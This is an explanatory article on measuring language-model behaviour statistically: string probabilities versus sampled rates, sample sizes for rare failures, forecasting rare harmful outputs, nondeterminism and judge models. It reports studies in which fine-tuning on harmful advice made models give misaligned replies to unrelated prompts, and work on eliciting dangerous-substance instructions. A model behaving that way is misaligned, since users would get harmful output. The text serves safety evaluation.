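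Some studies report that personality scores change with temperature. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave six models a 60-item questionnaire at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. As temperature rose, neuroticism scores fell (a correlation of −0.59) and extraversion scores rose (0.50), while the other three traits showed no significant trend. However, each model answered each item only once per temperature, and the analysis pooled all six models. Random answering would also push scores towards the middle of the scale, so the trends may not reflect a change in anything like personality.

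By contrast, the survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3's anxiety scores increased with temperature, and anxiety is normally considered part of neuroticism. For Llama 2, *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) found that no trait changed by more than about 0.2 points between T = 0.3 and T = 1. These studies used different models and questionnaires, and they don't support a general rule that raising the temperature makes a model more or less neurotic.

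## How should a tendency be measured when mode and samples disagree?

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and gives one compliant sentence a probability of 0.05 and each of 1,000 differently worded refusals a probability of 0.0006. If no other response has a probability above 0.05, the compliant sentence is the mode. A tester who compares it with any one refusal finds it about 83 times as probable. But the refusals have a combined probability of 0.60, so the model refuses in 60% of plain samples.

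The tester in this example compared the probabilities of single strings (exact sequences of tokens). The probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all strings that show it, and for refusal that sum is 0.60. Users of a product may see a different rate because the product may lower the temperature or truncate the distribution. The effect of these changes depends on how many openings lead to each behaviour.

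### One answer in many wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests, where a program often picks the listed answer with the highest probability. One question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so a wrong option such as "puddle" can score higher. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

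The correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:", so a phrase no longer ranks lower merely because it is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy part of ARC, another science test.

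The corrected score is a ratio that can exceed 1, so it doesn't estimate how often a model gives an answer. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) that it also penalises answers that suit many questions. A stock refusal suits many harmful requests, so the correction could understate a tendency to refuse.

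Wiegreffe and colleagues also give a simple test of whether unlisted wordings could change the result. They can't if

1 − (total probability of the listed answers) < P(top listed answer) − P(second listed answer)

If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to other words for a puddle, the total for puddle words would be 0.45, which is less than 0.55. In the refusal example, the two sentences differ by only 0.05 and leave 0.95 for other responses, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of response is more likely overall.

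Listing the options in the prompt moves probability onto them. With instruction-tuned models and two worked examples, unlisted wordings could have changed the prediction for at most 5% of questions. But listing the options lowered accuracy for some base models.

A tester can also measure many wordings at once by leaving out the end token. The probability of "I can't help" without an end token is the combined probability of every response that begins with those words. If all those responses are refusals, this sum is a lower limit on the probability of refusal. Comparing two complete responses requires including the end token, as the method in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) does.

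Even a correct ranking of the options doesn't show how often a model produces each one. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of misgendering, derives the lowest possible rate of disagreement between a test that picks the most probable pronoun and a sampled response. That rate is 1 minus the top pronoun's share of the probability of all pronouns. If the right pronoun has a 70% share, the ranking test finds no misgendering, but 30% of the sampled pronouns are wrong.

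### Fixed replies and free samples

Researchers often test a base model by comparing its probabilities for a preferred and a dispreferred completion, because a base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. But base models spread their probability over more wordings than post-trained models do, so the probability of a single completion is even weaker evidence of the behaviour as a whole.

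Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, measured emergent misalignment with both fixed replies and free samples. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For each test prompt, they subtracted the average log-probability per token of a fixed aligned reply from that of a fixed misaligned one. They also sampled replies at T = 1 without truncation, and a judge model graded them. The table covers nine prompts with 16 sampled replies each.

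| Training data | Score on fixed pairs | Misaligned samples |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Financial | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

All three scores are close to zero, so each model assigned the two fixed replies about the same probability per token. The rate of misaligned replies could still be almost anything, because nearly all the probability goes to other replies. The financial model is highest on both measures, while the medical and sports models are too close to rank with so few samples. Haseeb and Tahir note that the score does not directly estimate how often a model generates misaligned text. Because the medical model generated both replies in every pair, the scores may also be less suitable for the other two models.

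A small change in a per-token average can be a large change for a whole reply. On ten other prompts, fine-tuning raised the score by 0.29 or 0.30 for all three models. If both replies had 100 tokens, a rise of 0.29 per token would multiply the odds of one over the other by e²⁹, or about 4 trillion. That factor compares only two of the possible replies.

Fixed responses are more useful for following small changes during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tracked the log-probabilities of ten fixed responses while a model learned to write in Spanish or in capital letters. They asked the model to respond in a single word, which leaves few alternative wordings. To measure emergent misalignment, they instead sampled 100 responses to each of eight questions at a temperature of 1.

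### Settings for each question

Sampling at T = 1 without truncation measures the model's own distribution, because each response appears with the probability the model gives it. To measure what a product's users see, a tester has to sample with the product's default settings. Greedy decoding shows what users see only if the product uses it. It doesn't measure the model's distribution, because it gives only one response per prompt, which may not be the mode or show the most common behaviour.

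Developers of open models often include a file of recommended sampling settings with the model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) used these defaults to test 32 open models. This is a sensible way to compare models as people typically run them. But the models then differ in temperature and truncation as well as training, so we can't tell from the results which of these causes a difference.

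When a provider fixes the settings of a hosted model, outside testers can measure only the behaviour of the service. If they measure a rate of zero for a behaviour, the model may still give it some probability that truncation removes. The behaviour could appear if the provider changed the settings or if someone ran the same model elsewhere.

### How many samples to draw

If a behaviour has probability p in each independent response, the chance of seeing it at least once in n responses is

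1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Behaviour rate | Chance of seeing it in 3 samples | In 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 3% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1% | 29,956 |

The same formula gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/n on the rate when the behaviour never appears in n responses. If p were above about 3/n, the tester would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. After 300 responses without a failure, the rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million responses.

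Measuring a rate takes many more samples than detecting a behaviour. For a rare behaviour, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of times the behaviour appeared. To estimate a 1% rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value, a tester needs about 100 occurrences, which takes about 10,000 responses.

These figures assume that the samples represent the prompts of interest. Suppose 1% of prompts always produce a failure and the rest never do. Sampling one response to each of 300 random prompts has a 95% chance of finding a failure. Sampling 100 responses to each of three random prompts has only a 3% chance, even though the total number of responses is the same. Differences between prompts can only be measured by sampling more prompts, because repeated responses to the same prompt measure only the randomness within it.

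Rewording a prompt can change the measured rate by far more than the sampling error. Libert and colleagues drew 100 responses to each version of their newer dilemmas, which gives a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Yet for one model, rewordings that kept every morally relevant detail changed the rate by up to 99 points, and for eight of the nine models the largest change was over 50. Drawing 10,000 responses to one version would have given a precise rate for that wording, but wouldn't have shown how much the rate depends on wording. To reduce this problem, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports misalignment rates for base models with prompts in four syntaxes and two orderings.

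### A test of repeated sampling

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, compared a typical safety test with one that drew more responses per prompt. He gave four models about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark. With three responses per prompt at temperature 0, 81.7% of model-prompt pairs showed no failures. The larger test drew 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

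The deeper test found failures on prompts that had looked safe, and some prompts produced both refusals and compliance. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. Part of this difference may come from the change in scoring, because the benchmark uses a three-level scale and the failure rates count each response as either a failure or not.

A small sample gives a noisy estimate of a prompt's failure rate, but the estimate is not too low on average. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, three responses contain no failure in 94% of tests. In the other 6%, the estimate is at least 33%, and the average over many tests is still 2%. Broadwater concludes that small samples systematically underestimate the risk, which is true of the number of prompts on which a tester sees any failure, but not of the failure rate.

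The number of responses also affects comparisons between temperatures. If a prompt fails 1% of the time at every temperature, at least one failure appears in 63% of tests with 100 responses, but in only 18% of tests with 20. Counting prompts with any failure would make the highest temperature look safest in this design because it has the fewest responses. The average failure rate avoids this problem.

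### Forecasting behaviours too rare to see

A model that answers billions of queries can fail in ways that no test of practical size would show directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from the riskiest queries in a small test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour. These probabilities differ between queries even when every sampled response is harmless, and the largest ones help predict what a bigger set of queries would contain.

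1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

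The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, as in the step from −6 to −4, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. A test with one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

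The team tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The team made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results from larger sets. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, both for these forecasts and for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

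| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure over all queries, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. The method underestimated that query's probability in 34% of cases, while the bell curve did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

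Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, because a program can compute either without sampling. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this misses responses that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, they drew at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted any response that contained the keyword. Their forecasts of the probability of such a response to the riskiest query were off by 0.17 on average. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed one half.

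Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, and the queries in both came from the same source. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The forecast also uses only ten values, and the line may change direction beyond them. The forecast is useful as a warning about the order of magnitude, but it can't show that a rare failure won't happen.

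### Spending samples where failures are likely

Other methods estimate a small probability directly by using more of the computation on promising cases. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample many responses in parallel. They periodically use the network's internal activity to shift computation towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the rare behaviour. Methods of this kind give each unfinished response a weight. If a program replaces a response of weight 0.01 with ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.001. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that show the behaviour, so the extra copies don't inflate it.

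*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often rare behaviour occurs in models that a tester can reach only through a provider's interface. It defines a distribution of prompts, then estimates the probability of a severe response to a prompt drawn from it. The estimates agreed closely with plain repeated sampling where the team ran both, but nobody has checked the much smaller probabilities the method could also produce.

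A search that optimises prompts until a model fails does not estimate how likely that failure is, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. The prompt it finds may be one that no user would ever write.

### Why temperature 0 isn't repeatable

Testers sometimes choose greedy decoding so that others can reproduce their results. But the outputs of hosted models vary even at temperature 0, because other users' requests change the order in which a server adds rounded numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the order can change the result, since (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

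Thinking Machines Lab found that a server produces exactly the same output when it handles exactly the same set of requests. This means that the unpredictable order in which parallel processor cores finish, a common explanation for varying output, isn't the main cause. A tester can't control other users' requests, so the output can still vary between runs.

According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Greedy decoding can magnify it. If rounding moves one of two options from 0.501 to 0.499, its rate under plain sampling changes by 0.2 percentage points, but the greedy choice flips. If a prompt fails only some of the time at temperature 0, its failure rate therefore depends on near-ties and server traffic, and is a poor measure of the model's probabilities.

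Such flips are more likely in long responses. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much accuracy varied on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the standard deviation reached 12.6 percentage points in one configuration. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning, it was at most 2.7 points.

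Engineers can remove the variation, but doing so slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, a program for running open models. SGLang also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so a tester can reproduce samples drawn at T = 1. A tester who controls the server therefore doesn't need greedy decoding to get reproducible results.

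### Judges and incoherent text

A judge model has to decide whether each reply shows the behaviour, and its verdicts are least reliable on incoherent text. Haseeb and Tahir counted a reply as misaligned only if the judge rated its coherence at 70 or more out of 100, but kept incoherent replies in the total. For the medical model, this gave 56 misaligned replies out of 144, or 38.9%. Among the 109 coherent replies, the rate was 51%.

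Tan and colleagues removed replies with a coherence below 30 before computing the rate. They also counted an alignment score below 50 as misaligned, whereas Haseeb and Tahir required a score below 30. So rates from the two papers are not comparable, even though both describe emergent misalignment at T = 1.

Li and colleagues had their judge classify each response nine times and took the majority verdict. If each vote is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if the judge misclassifies a certain kind of gibberish in 60% of votes, the majority is wrong on 73% of those responses. Voting makes a judge more consistent, but people still have to check a sample of its verdicts, especially on incoherent text.

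### What to report

A report on a model's tendency should state:

- the model version, the date of the test, and the service or program that ran the model;
- the system prompt, temperature, truncation and length limit, and which of these the provider fixed;
- whether each figure is the probability of one string, the total for a group of strings, or a rate among samples;
- the number of prompts, of wordings per prompt and of samples per wording, with an error range that covers all three;
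- the number of times the behaviour appeared, or an upper bound if it never did;
- the judge, its settings and thresholds, and how many responses were incoherent or cut off, with the rate both including and excluding them.
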